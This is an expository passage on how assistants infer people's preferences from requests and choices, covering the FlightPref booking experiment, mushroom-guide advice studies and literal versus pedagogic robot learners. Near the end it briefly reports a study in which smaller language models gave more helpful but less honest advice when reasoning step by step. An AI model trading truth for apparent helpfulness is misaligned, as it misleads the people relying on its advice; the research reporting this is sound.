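Blumberg and Hawthorne leave open how context determines the alternatives. They find it plausible that the alternatives depend partly on what the person is deciding and which outcomes she can control, and they are open to a reviewer's suggestion that emphasis matters too. The agent can't tell from the flights on his screen what his customer is comparing them with. If she had already ruled out changing planes and was deciding between the JetBlue flight and driving, her request would show only that she preferred flying JetBlue to driving.

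## FlightPref: an experiment on inferring preferences from booking requests

The travel agent guessed that travellers name what they care about half the time and otherwise only identify the flight. Lin and colleagues, whose paper supplied the JetBlue request, built a computer model on the same assumption and tested it with requests people typed while playing a flight-booking game. The game and the resulting dataset are both called FlightPref. The model had to use each customer's requests to predict which flights she would want from new lists.

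### Commands and clicks

Many earlier programs treated a request in plain language as a command that applied only to the current situation. Such a program learns to turn "go three steps forward to the door" into the right movements. Given "I'd like the JetBlue flight", it books the flight but learns nothing that would help it choose one if the customer leaves the choice to it next month.

Another approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers preferences from behaviour rather than words. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a scoring rule and the program learns to act in ways that score well. The inverse version, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, looks for scoring rules that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. The agent did this informally when he worked out from the silent click that J + N must be greater than 130.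 He also ran into the method's usual weakness, which is that many scoring rules fit the same choice.

Some researchers had already added language to this method with programs that worked out which action a sentence referred to and then inferred preferences from the action. Lin and colleagues object that the wording can reveal something about preferences that the action doesn't. In their version of the JetBlue example, the flight is also expensive, so a program that uses only the flight would guess that the customer may like expensive JetBlue flights. But she called it "the JetBlue flight" when she could have called it "the expensive flight", which makes the airline the more likely reason for her choice. The program should stay unsure about her price preference, since she may prefer cheap flights but have paid more to fly JetBlue.

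Less is lost with a command like "go to the red door", which describes the whole goal. A booking request usually doesn't.

### A speaker with two aims

The model uses the scoring formula from the earlier example, r(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ), with eight features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, lists them as arrival time before the meeting, longest stop, number of stops, price, and one for each airline (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest).

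The next part describes how a customer with weights θ, looking at an option set M, chooses her words u. She may want to get the right flight now, or she may want to describe her tastes so that the assistant can book for her later. Lin and colleagues mix the two aims:

P(u given θ, M) = α × P_action(u given θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u given θ)

P_action is the probability that she would say u if she cared only about today's booking, and P_reward is the probability that she would say it if she were only describing her tastes. The second term does not include the option set M because the model assumes that people describe their tastes the same way whichever flights are on the screen. Lin and colleagues call α, a number between 0 and 1, the speaker's "nearsightedness". A speaker with α = 1 thinks only of today's booking.

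P_action has two parts, because she has to want a flight and then find words for it:

P_action(u given θ, M) = the sum, over the flights ξ in M, of P_refer(u given ξ, M) × P_opt(ξ given θ, M)

P_opt is the probability that she wants flight ξ. It is proportional to exp(β × r(ξ)), so she is more likely to want a flight with a better score, and a larger β strengthens this tendency. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, so she always asks for her top-scoring flight. P_refer is the probability that she uses the words u for that flight. The model estimates it using a simple listener who treats every request as a command. A phrase is more likely if that listener would more reliably pick the right flight on hearing it.

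The assistant then runs this description of the speaker backwards, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ given u, M) is proportional to P(u given θ, M) × P(θ)

With α = 0.5, these formulas reproduce the agent's calculation for the first screen. The loyal traveller and the nonstop traveller both want the JetBlue flight. A simple listener would pick that flight on hearing either "JetBlue" or "nonstop", so P_refer is 0.5 for each label. P_reward("JetBlue") is 1 for the loyal traveller and 0 for the nonstop traveller. The loyal traveller therefore says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the nonstop traveller with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. These likelihoods raised the probability of loyalty from 1/7, based on the choice alone, to 1/3.

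For other values of α, the likelihood ratio between the two travellers works out as (2 − α) ÷ α. The agent's conclusion changes a great deal with it:

| α | Likelihood ratio, loyal to nonstop | Probability that she is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 0 | unlimited | 1 |

On the second screen, where Delta is also nonstop, the formulas give a 0.45 probability of loyalty after "JetBlue", instead of the 0.4 calculated earlier. In the earlier calculation, the agent had assumed that nobody trying to identify the JetBlue flight would call it "nonstop". In Lin and colleagues' model some people do, though only half as often as they say "JetBlue", because a simple listener who heard "nonstop" would pick the right flight half the time.

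Over several rounds, the assistant uses the result of one round as the starting point for the next:

P(θ given rounds 1 to i) is proportional to P(θ given round i) × P(θ given rounds 1 to i − 1)

This treats each sentence as fresh evidence about the same fixed weights. Suppose the traveller sees the first screen again a month later and again asks for "the JetBlue flight". The odds of loyal against nonstop go from 3:6 to 9:6, and the probability that she is loyal rises from 0.33 to 0.6. If she habitually calls flights by their airline, the second request should have barely changed that probability.

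### Customers with invented tastes

Lin and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paired them at random. One played a customer and the other a personal assistant who books flights for the customer's business meetings. Each customer received a set of eight weights, hidden from the assistant, with each weight drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so there were 390,625 possible sets. Workers read in the instructions that these preferences were "fake" and that they should pretend the preferences were real.

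In the first round, both players saw the same three flights and the customer typed a description of the one she wanted. Each of the five later rounds had three new flights, and the assistant could either guess which one she wanted or ask her for another description. If he guessed wrong, she had to describe the right flight. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking lost 20. If those were the only points at stake in a round, guessing would score better on average than asking when the assistant was more than 64 percent sure.

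Each pair played six games with different weights. The workers earned $4 for about half an hour, plus 20 cents for every 25 points, so the customer earned more when her descriptions helped the assistant guess correctly later. The instructions also encouraged such descriptions by asking her to imagine an assistant who knows that "Bob hates redeyes" and books him an afternoon JetBlue flight without asking.

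The 813 games produced 2,568 requests, about three per game. Some did little more than pick out a flight, such as "jetblue one" and "i like the flight that is $64". In others, customers tried to describe all their weights. One customer asked for "any airline but jet blue", called price and number of stops "a bad factor", and added that Delta would be good if it was affordable. But she didn't say how much extra she would pay to avoid a stop, so the assistant couldn't tell which flight she would want if the cheapest one had more stops than the others.

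Many requests both identified a flight and hinted at a preference. "One stop that is short" suggests that the customer dislikes long layovers, though it may only describe this flight. A few requests sound odd because the weights were random. "Even american is undesirable, paying more is important" makes sense only if the customer was instructed to like high fares.

### How the model learned to read requests

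Lin and colleagues kept the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation and used the others to develop the model. The model used a simple listener to estimate which flight a phrase refers to and a simple speaker to estimate how people describe their weights. Both were small neural networks built around BERT, an early language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

The training data had no labels showing which requests identified a flight and which described tastes. So during training the program estimated how likely each request was to be of each kind, and the speaker network learned mostly from requests that seemed to describe tastes. Lin and colleagues also created false examples by swapping words, such as replacing "jetblue" with "southwest", so that the network would learn to connect an airline's name with that airline's weight.

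The model inferred a customer's preferences by comparing her words with a fixed list of other things she might have said. The list contained short requests from the training data with no digits in them, so it had no labels like "the $340 one". Lin and colleagues also tried two versions that inferred the weights directly from a sentence, without estimating how likely a customer was to choose that sentence over others. These scored 53.6 and 52.7 percent on the test described below, compared with 59.1 percent for the full model, which is good evidence that accounting for the customer's choice of words improved the results.

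### Scores on flights the model had not seen

After each request, Lin and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 new sets of three flights. They averaged its estimate for each weight and used these averages to pick a flight from each set. Held-out accuracy is the share of sets in which this flight was the best one under the customer's real weights. Random guessing would score about 33 percent.

The researchers compared three values of α. With α = 1, the model learned only from the flight that a request referred to, as in inverse reinforcement learning. With α = 0, it learned only from the wording, and with α = 0.5 it used both. They also calculated scores for *oracles*, imaginary assistants that were given information no real assistant would have. Some were given the exact values of a few of the eight weights and no information about the rest.

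| Source of information | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| One weight known exactly | 43.0% |
| Two weights known exactly | 51.5% |
| Flights only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Wording only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Flights and wording (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Three weights known exactly | 60.2% |
| Whichever of flights or wording did better that round | 62.9% |
| Four weights known exactly | 64.7% |

Adding the wording to the flights raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, which is the 12 percent relative improvement that Lin and colleagues report at the start of their paper. Adding the flights to the wording raised it by only 1.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant. A program limited to one source would have done better with the customer's words than with the flight she asked for.

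The test is hard even for an oracle given some of the true weights. Each missing weight is equally likely to be any of the five values, which average zero, so the oracle in effect ignores that feature and ranks the flights on the features whose weights it has. Given four of the eight weights, it still picks the wrong flight more than a third of the time. The full model did nearly as well as an oracle given three.

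The oracle's features were chosen at random, and one weight in five is zero, so they often included one the customer didn't care about. An assistant that knew a customer's three strongest preferences should do better than 60 percent, so this result doesn't mean the model had learned them.

### Why words help early and flights help later

The wording gave the full model its biggest advantage over the flights-only version after only one or two requests. Customers tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, which affect the most choices. A single flight is much less informative because many different sets of weights would have led to the same choice.

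With more requests, the flights-only version caught up somewhat, and the full model's lead over the wording-only version generally grew. Lin and colleagues explain that customers kept mentioning the same features, while each new choice gave evidence about all eight features.

The same thing would happen at the travel agent's desk. Suppose the traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" three times:

| Trip | JetBlue | American | What her choice implies |
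|---|---|---|---|
| First | nonstop, $340 | one stop, $210 | J + N > 130 |
| Second | nonstop, $400 | one stop, $210 | J + N > 190 |
| Third | one stop, $250 | one stop, $210 | J > 40 |

She uses the same words each time, so they add little after the first trip. Her third choice rules out the possibility that she cares only about stops and price, which she could not do for certain by repeating "JetBlue", however many times she said it.

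The evidence for this later advantage is thin. Using the flights as well as the wording gave a statistically significant improvement only after five or more requests, and the evaluation games contained fewer than 25 cases with five requests and fewer than 25 with six. These games were also unusual, because a customer made five or six requests only if her assistant kept asking for help or guessing wrong.

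Sometimes the two sources provided evidence about different features in the same round. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the customer mentioned price and stops but not arrival time. The wording-only version updated its estimates for price and stops. The flights-only version inferred that she liked to arrive well before her meeting, because that would explain why the flight she requested was the best of the three. The full model used both sources of evidence.

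The full model could have gained more from the flights if it had always known which one the customer meant. The simple listener picked the right flight only 74 percent of the time, and each mistake gave the model false evidence about her tastes. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds the listener got wrong, the full model's lead over wording alone after six requests grew from 2 to 6 percent. They suggest letting customers click on the flight as well as describe it. The agent already has this advantage because he knows which flight he booked.

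### Nearsighted and farsighted requests

Lin and colleagues call a request *nearsighted* if it is tailored to the present choice, for instance by giving just enough detail to identify the flight, and *farsighted* if it reveals a lot about the customer's tastes. To see whether this difference explained why the two sources complemented each other, they ranked requests by how much better one version of the model did than the other after both had learned from that request alone.

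The wording-only version had its largest advantage, 52 percentage points, on a plainly farsighted request. It began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" and went on to praise JetBlue, Southwest, long stopovers and early arrival. The flights-only version had its largest advantage, 37 points, on "the cheaper the better", followed by "like american airlines best".

But neither of those last two requests is really nearsighted. Both sound like general statements of taste, and "the cheaper the better" doesn't identify a flight unless the listener looks up the fares. Both are just short and mention only one feature, so the model can learn more from the other features of the chosen flight. How much a request reveals about someone's tastes is a separate question from whether she meant to describe them.

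The oracle that switched between the two sources scored 62.9 percent, 3.8 points more than the full model. In each round it used whichever version had scored better, which no assistant could know at the time, and choosing afterwards raises the score somewhat by luck alone. Still, the gap suggests that the model lost accuracy by giving every request the same α. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 throughout, so their result doesn't show that people divide their requests evenly between the two aims.

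They leave open how an assistant should tell a general preference from a detail that only identifies a flight. When a customer says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", she may like JetBlue in general, or she may want this flight for some other reason and be using the airline's name to identify it. The word "like" doesn't settle which, because customers also use it with details that clearly aren't lasting preferences, as in "i like the flight that is $64".

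The other flights on the screen can help the assistant judge whether a word in the request reflects a preference. If there are two JetBlue flights and one is cheaper, the customer needs both "cheap" and "jetblue" to identify hers, so neither word is much evidence of her tastes. If only one flight on the screen is cheap, she could have left out "jetblue", so including it is somewhat better evidence that she likes the airline.

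Lin and colleagues suggest that an assistant might adjust to the wording of the request or to what it knows about the user. The table of α values shows how much this could change the inference. A customer who has always identified flights by their exact fare is probably a nearsighted speaker. If she now says "the JetBlue flight" and the agent puts her α at 0.9, he should give loyalty a probability of 0.17. For a customer who usually explains her tastes at length, he might put α at 0.2, and the same words should lead him to give loyalty a probability of 0.6. Experiments with mushroom guides suggest that a speaker's α may also depend on how many later decisions she expects the listener to make.

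### What the game left out

Because Lin and colleagues had assigned each customer's weights, they could score the model on 1,000 further choices without asking her. But assigning the weights also removed most of the reasons that made the original request hard to interpret. No customer in the game had a voucher, was booking for her mother or was joining a colleague. Each customer's weights stayed the same for all six rounds, and the scoring formula was correct by design. The experiment therefore tests how well a program can recover fixed weights from people's words when such weights exist, but it can't show that real travellers have them. For *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had 500 people state their own flight preferences and then act on them, and the choices did not always match the statements.

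The random weights made the task harder than real booking in one way. About two in five customers received a positive weight on price, so the model couldn't assume that people like cheap flights. Lin and colleagues propose that later studies should give the model a realistic prior and should let people express their real preferences.

The payments probably made customers' wording more informative than a real traveller's would be. Customers earned more if the assistant could guess their later choices, and they could see their weights as they typed. Someone who calls price "a bad factor for me" seems to be describing the weight she was shown. A real traveller who wants one ticket has much less reason to explain her preferences, and may not know them well enough to do so.

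The choice of evaluation games probably biased the results in the same direction. A game scored well when the assistant guessed correctly without asking for help, which is easier when the customer describes her tastes clearly at the start. The 91 best games, about one in nine, may therefore contain a higher share of farsighted requests than the rest. If so, the wording-only score of 57.8 percent is too high for customers in general, and the advantage of words over flights may be smaller than it looks. It could even disappear among customers who say only "jetblue one".

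### What later researchers kept

The task is still relevant, but the scores come from small language models of 2022, so the 74 percent is not a limit on how well a current assistant can find the flight a customer wants.

Peng and colleagues reused the requests for 20 sets of weights, dropped the repeated rounds, and split each choice among three flights into two pairwise comparisons. They asked GPT-4, a much larger language model, to mark which features each request mentioned, and assumed that the unmentioned features hadn't affected that comparison. This let their program learn the weights from fewer examples than it needed with comparisons alone.

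*QuickLAP* (2025) also combines words with actions, in this case a person's physical corrections to a robot's behavior. A language model turns the person's words into a suggested change to the weights, and the program combines this with the evidence from the physical correction. *QuickLAP* has no counterpart to Lin and colleagues' speaker, because it treats a full model of how people phrase such corrections as infeasible.

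Qiu and colleagues kept the three flights, the hidden weights and the test on unseen options, but removed the customer's descriptions, so the assistant sees only which flight she picks. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues still used this version, with the same five possible values for each weight, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026).

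## Mushroom guides: advice for one occasion and advice for many

Every customer in FlightPref knew that her assistant would soon choose for her again, so the game couldn't show whether people speak differently when they need help only once. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How to talk so AI will learn* with a game about picking mushrooms. Participants played guides who advised tourists. Some tourists picked one mushroom with the guide beside them and went home, while others then picked more without the guide.

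A guide could give two kinds of advice. "Take the spotted red mushroom" is an *instruction*, because it tells the tourist which action to take now. "Spotted mushrooms are worth 1 point" is a *description*, which tells him how much a feature is worth and leaves the choice to him. If the worth of a feature depends on the speaker's own tastes, as in "I'd pay a lot to avoid a stop", the description is a *preference description*. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" expresses a desire, but it is an instruction to the travel agent to book that flight.

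The difference also appears outside games. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a friend who is about to step into a busy street. Both "Cross after that car passes!" and "Look both ways!" would get him across safely, but "Look both ways!" will also be good advice at the next road.

### How the best advice changes with the horizon

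The *horizon*, written H, is the number of choices the speaker expects the listener to make on the strength of what she says. It is 1 for a tourist who picks a mushroom and goes home, and 4 for a tourist who will visit three more patches. Sumers and colleagues assume that a helpful guide wants the tourist to score as many points as possible, so she values a piece of advice by the points it should earn him per patch:

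value of advice = (1/H) × present value + (1 − 1/H) × future value

The present value is the number of points the tourist can expect in the patch in front of him after hearing the advice. The future value is the number he can expect in a later patch, averaged over all the patches he might find. With H = 1, only the present patch counts. With H = 4, it makes up a quarter of the total. (The fraction 1/H does a similar job to α in Lin and colleagues' model, but here it depends on the listener's plans.)

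Suppose the mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, and each mushroom's score is the sum of the two:

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The guide and the tourist are looking at a patch with a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a spotted blue one. The tourist knows nothing about mushrooms. If he gets a description, he takes the mushroom that seems best based on it and chooses at random between ties. If he gets an instruction to pick a certain mushroom, he follows it whenever that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. Each later patch has three different mushrooms, and all 84 combinations are equally likely.

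| Advice | Present value | Future value | Total, H = 1 | Total, H = 2 | Total, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction gets the tourist the best mushroom in this patch but helps him little later, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The warning about blue leaves him to choose between the two red mushrooms here, but it will keep him away from blue ones in almost every later patch. The advice about green is useless now because this patch has no green mushrooms. From H = 3 onwards it is still the best thing to say, because green matters most in the patches he hasn't seen.

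In Sumers and colleagues' own simulation, the best advice changes in the same order. The simulated guide directs the tourist to a spotted red mushroom at short horizons, warns him about blue mushrooms at intermediate horizons, and recommends green ones at long horizons.

The instruction is better at H = 1 in this example because no single true description picks out the spotted red mushroom. If the blue mushroom were striped instead of spotted, "Spotted is worth 1" would pick out the red one just as well and be more useful later. A single description is more likely to pick out the best mushroom from three than from a larger patch, so the simulated guides gave more instructions when the patches were larger. Similarly, a traveller looking at fifty flights might ask for one by name, even though she expects the agent to book for her again, because no short description of her tastes would get her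 the right flight today.

### What the guides said

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. They taught the participants the value of every feature, tested them on the values, and let them look the values up during the game. Each participant then advised 28 tourists. Each tourist's itinerary showed his current patch and zero, one or three further patches, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4. The guides never learned which mushrooms the tourists took, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

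Participants chose their advice from drop-down menus with nine instructions, one for each kind of mushroom, and sixteen descriptions. After the researchers removed people who failed attention or comprehension checks, 99 participants and 2,772 pieces of advice remained.

The guides favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. Their preference changed much more between one patch and two than between two and four, where the change was only just statistically significant. So guides seem to have cared mainly about whether the tourist would have to choose again. Nearly all of them used both kinds of advice. The figure is 96 of 99 in the paper's main text but 93 in its appendix, which lists three guides who only gave instructions and three who only gave descriptions.

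The real guides almost always chose true descriptions, although the model predicted that they would exaggerate, for instance by saying spotted mushrooms were worth 2 points when they were worth 1. Exaggeration earns a simulated tourist points because he doesn't always take the mushroom that looks best, but is more likely to take it if it looks much better than the others.

A false description can work well once and then mislead. In the 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues had a speaker choose whatever description would most help the listener with the options in front of him. Only 36 percent of what she said was true. The listener averaged 1.28 points on those options but 0.52 across all the sets he might face, slightly less than the 0.54 he got from a speaker who picked true descriptions at random. The simulated speaker became more truthful when she had to consider more of the listener's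 possible choices. Similarly, a traveller who falsely tells the agent "I only fly JetBlue" to stop him suggesting alternatives gets the right ticket this time but gives him a false belief about her preferences.

### What a tourist can learn from the advice

Sumers and colleagues then compared five simulated tourists who heard the real guides' advice. A *literal* tourist takes a description at face value, follows an instruction when he can, and learns nothing else from it. The other four use pragmatic inference, which means they infer what the mushrooms are worth by assuming that a helpful guide chose this advice over the rest of the menu. The result depends on the guide's horizon, H. One tourist knows the true horizon, one always assumes it is 1, one always assumes 4, and one infers it from the advice.

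| Tourist | Average points in a later patch |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Infers H | 0.94 |

A tourist who picked at random would average 0, and one who knew every value would average 1.75. The tourist who inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one who knew it. The difference is statistically significant, and it probably arose because guides didn't follow the model exactly. Some gave an instruction even when the tourist had three more patches to visit. A tourist who relies on the itinerary will read too much into that instruction, while one who infers the horizon from the advice can conclude that the guide was thinking only of the first patch.

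To infer the horizon, the tourist applies Bayes' rule to the mushroom values and the horizon together:

P(values given advice) is proportional to the sum, over each possible H, of P(advice given values, H) × P(H) × P(values)

As a simplified example, suppose guides give an instruction rather than a description nine times in ten when the horizon H is 1 and three times in ten when H is 4, and the two horizons are equally common. After an instruction, the odds that the guide had only this patch in mind are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. After a description, they are 1 to 7, a probability of 0.125.

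The tourist's conclusions about mushrooms should then depend on the horizon. Suppose the guide says "Take the spotted red one" in the patch described earlier. If she was thinking only of this patch, he learns that spotted red beats solid red and spotted blue, so spots are better than no pattern and red is better than blue. He learns nothing about green. If he instead assumes that she had later patches in mind, he will reason that she would have mentioned green if it were valuable. He may then conclude that spotted red is one of the best mushrooms, and pass up a spotted green one worth 3 points for a spotted red one worth 1.

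The travel agent risks the same mistake. The traveller said nothing about price or arrival times when she asked for the JetBlue flight. If she had been setting up a profile for years of bookings, her silence would suggest that neither matters much to her. But she gave an instruction, which suggests she was thinking about one trip and had no reason to mention anything beyond what would get her that ticket. The agent can still assume in later bookings that J + N is greater than 130, because her choice implies it.

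*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a simulation study that came before the experiment, measured how many points a tourist loses by making this mistake. The guide had a horizon of 1, but the tourist assumed longer and longer horizons. He generalised too far and earned fewer points in later patches than a literal tourist, who drew no conclusions.

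The agent still has reason to consider instructions when he thinks about later trips. In the experiment, pragmatic inference was most valuable after instructions. The tourist who inferred the horizon averaged 0.42 points more than the literal tourist after an instruction, but 0.07 points less after a description. A literal tourist who has heard "Take the spotted red one" can only guess when there is no such mushroom, so even a cautious inference about spots and colours helps a great deal.

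The small loss on descriptions arises because the guides are honest but the tourist in the model expects exaggeration. When he hears that spotted mushrooms are worth 1 point, he gives some weight to other values instead of simply believing it. A tourist who took descriptions literally and used inference only for instructions would have averaged between 0.97 and 0.98, better than any of the five. Perhaps the travel agent should likewise take a customer's word when she says she hates changing planes, and infer preferences only from requests like "the JetBlue flight".

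Sumers and colleagues also let the simulated tourists learn from experience after hearing the advice. They measured regret, the total points a tourist loses by not always taking the best mushroom available. Over 25 picks, a tourist with no advice lost 12.14 points, a literal tourist 10.23, and the one who inferred the horizon 9.55. The literal tourist learned quickly at first but never caught up, because he treated every instruction as a permanent rule. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom. A literal tourist told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after he discovered that spotted green ones were probably worth more.

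### When the listener wrongly assumes that the speaker is teaching

Pragmatic inference relies on a theory about the speaker, and the theory can be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: to treat someone as a teacher when she is just getting on with things, or to miss the fact that she is teaching. They study robots that learn from what people do. A *pedagogic* robot assumes that the person chose her actions to inform it. A *literal* robot assumes that she simply did what was best for her. It still infers her preferences from her behaviour, so among the tourists it is closest to the one who assumes H = 1. (The literal tourist, who only obeys, makes no such inference.)

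In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person who knows the rule. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to grass being allowed, then sees someone walking on the pavement. The literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3. The pedagogic robot lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking, the pedagogic robot may be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

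One way to score the robots is to take the gap between the probability they give to "grass is allowed" and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't), square it, and average over all the cases. Lower scores are better:

| | The person is teaching | The person is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal robot | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Each robot is wrong about the person in one of the four pairings. The literal robot's mistake does little harm, because a teacher's behaviour is clear enough to help even a robot that doesn't treat her as a teacher. The pedagogic robot gets the worst score in the table when it wrongly assumes the person is teaching.

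Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof takes three steps:

- The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal robot.
- A teacher adapts her behaviour to help a literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with her as with someone who isn't teaching.
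- The literal robot responds as well as possible to someone who isn't teaching, so with that person it does at least as well as the pedagogic robot.

Together, the second and third steps show that a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a non-teacher. The proof holds however irrational people are, as long as their attempts to teach a literal robot don't make it do worse.

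But the theorem compares two mistakes made with two different people, and a robot usually has to choose one assumption before it knows whom it will meet. The better choice depends on how common teachers are. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains about 0.06 when it meets a teacher and loses about 0.08 when it doesn't, so it does better on average if more than 60 percent of people are teaching.

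The mushroom scores fit this. The tourist who always assumed H = 4 scored 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the one who always assumed H = 1. That gap may not be evidence against caution, because about two-thirds of the advice in that experiment went to tourists who had more patches to visit. An agent whose customers mostly want one ticket could expect a different result.

### The test on people's demonstrations

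Milli and Dragan tested the theorem on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In half the experiment, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and they earned the learner's points as a bonus. In this condition, people often took detours over several safe colours, or looped over the same safe tiles, to make the rules clear.

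The robots had to work out the rules from the routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It did better when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as it expected, so the problem was how real people teach.

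Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching condition weren't teaching much. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

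The researchers also tried the obvious fix of giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, in which each move could be either a teaching move or an ordinary one. This model predicted the routes far better but didn't improve the robot's guesses about the rules. They use a small numerical example to explain how a better model of behaviour can even lead to worse inferences.

The same numbers apply to a travel agent with nine customers. Three are loyal to JetBlue and six want a nonstop flight. One of the loyal customers and two of the nonstop ones ask for "the JetBlue flight", while the others say things that reveal their type. So a customer who uses the phrase is loyal with probability 1/3. The agent, however, wrongly believes that the two types are equally common. If he knows exactly how each type talks, he will put the probability of loyalty at 1/2. If he mistakenly thinks that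 nonstop customers use the phrase twice as often as they do, he will arrive at the correct 1/3. The second error cancels out the first, so correcting only one of them would make his estimate less accurate.

### Can the listener work out the horizon?

Sumers and colleagues accept that a listener who assumes a horizon can go wrong, but argue that he should infer it. Their scores support this, since the tourist who inferred the horizon outscored both who assumed one. His lead over the tourist who assumed H = 4 was only about 0.03 points, though it was statistically reliable. They had tuned one setting, how consistently guides choose the best advice, on the same 2,772 messages. This probably inflated the result only a little, because he scored between 0.91 and 0.94 at every value they tried except the lowest.

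It is less clear why inference worked for mushrooms when a more flexible model of people did not help the robot on the grid. One likely reason is that the menus made the speaker's aim unusually easy to see. A guide had to press either a button for instructing or a button for teaching, and the researchers had explained the difference beforehand. A person's route across a grid has no such label. Ordinary requests, including many in FlightPref, fall somewhere between the two.

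The guides, who picked their instructions from menus, also could not choose which label to use, and that choice is what the travel agent has been trying to interpret. Every instruction named both the colour and the texture, so no guide could reveal what she cared about by mentioning only one. The agent can use the horizon to infer how far ahead the traveller was probably thinking, but he still needs a separate explanation of why she said "JetBlue" when she could have said "nonstop".

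Each guide could send a tourist only one message. A real traveller can say both which flight to book now and what she usually prefers, as in "Book the JetBlue one, but normally I just want whatever's nonstop." The agent can also ask her questions. The tourists knew exactly what every message meant, down to the number of points, whereas an agent who hears that a customer likes "cheap" flights has to guess what she considers cheap.

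The guides may also have had more reason to give descriptions than real speakers do. The researchers had told them that a tourist who couldn't find the mushroom named in an instruction would pick one at random. Few people expect a travel agent to pick flights at random. A traveller who trusts her agent to draw sensible conclusions may keep requesting specific flights for years and leave him to notice the pattern, in which case her instructions would not show that she was thinking of only one trip.

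Later work has moved from menus towards free text, with mixed results. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a study of advice in video games, computer learners gained more from advice written by a language model than from advice written by people, largely because the model's messages were more complete. People leave out things that would have helped, so a listener who treats a person's silence as informative may be misled.

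*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) tested language models as guides in a game of the same design. It examined whether they preferred true or useful advice, but did not compare advice for one occasion with advice for many. When the smaller models reasoned step by step before answering, their advice became more helpful and often less honest. The human guides had mostly told the truth, so a listener adjusted to human guides could misread advice from a language model.

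Designers of assistants now have to distinguish instructions from lasting preferences. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a small language model outputs yes or no on whether a user's message should govern all later answers. "Keep all future answers under 200 words" should, because it says "all future", while "this article" limits "Summarize this article in 200 words" to a single answer. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has no such words, and a yes-or-no output can't record a one-in-three probability that the traveller is loyal to the airline.

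## Flight choices without words: what models and people infer

The traveller's request and the mushroom guides' advice were both in words, but often we see only what someone chooses. When the traveller clicked on the JetBlue flight without saying anything, the probability that she was loyal to the airline rose only from 1/10 to 1/7. Psychologists have tested how well people infer preferences from choices alone, starting with small children, and computer scientists have run a similar test on language models using flight bookings.

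### A puppet that keeps taking the same toy

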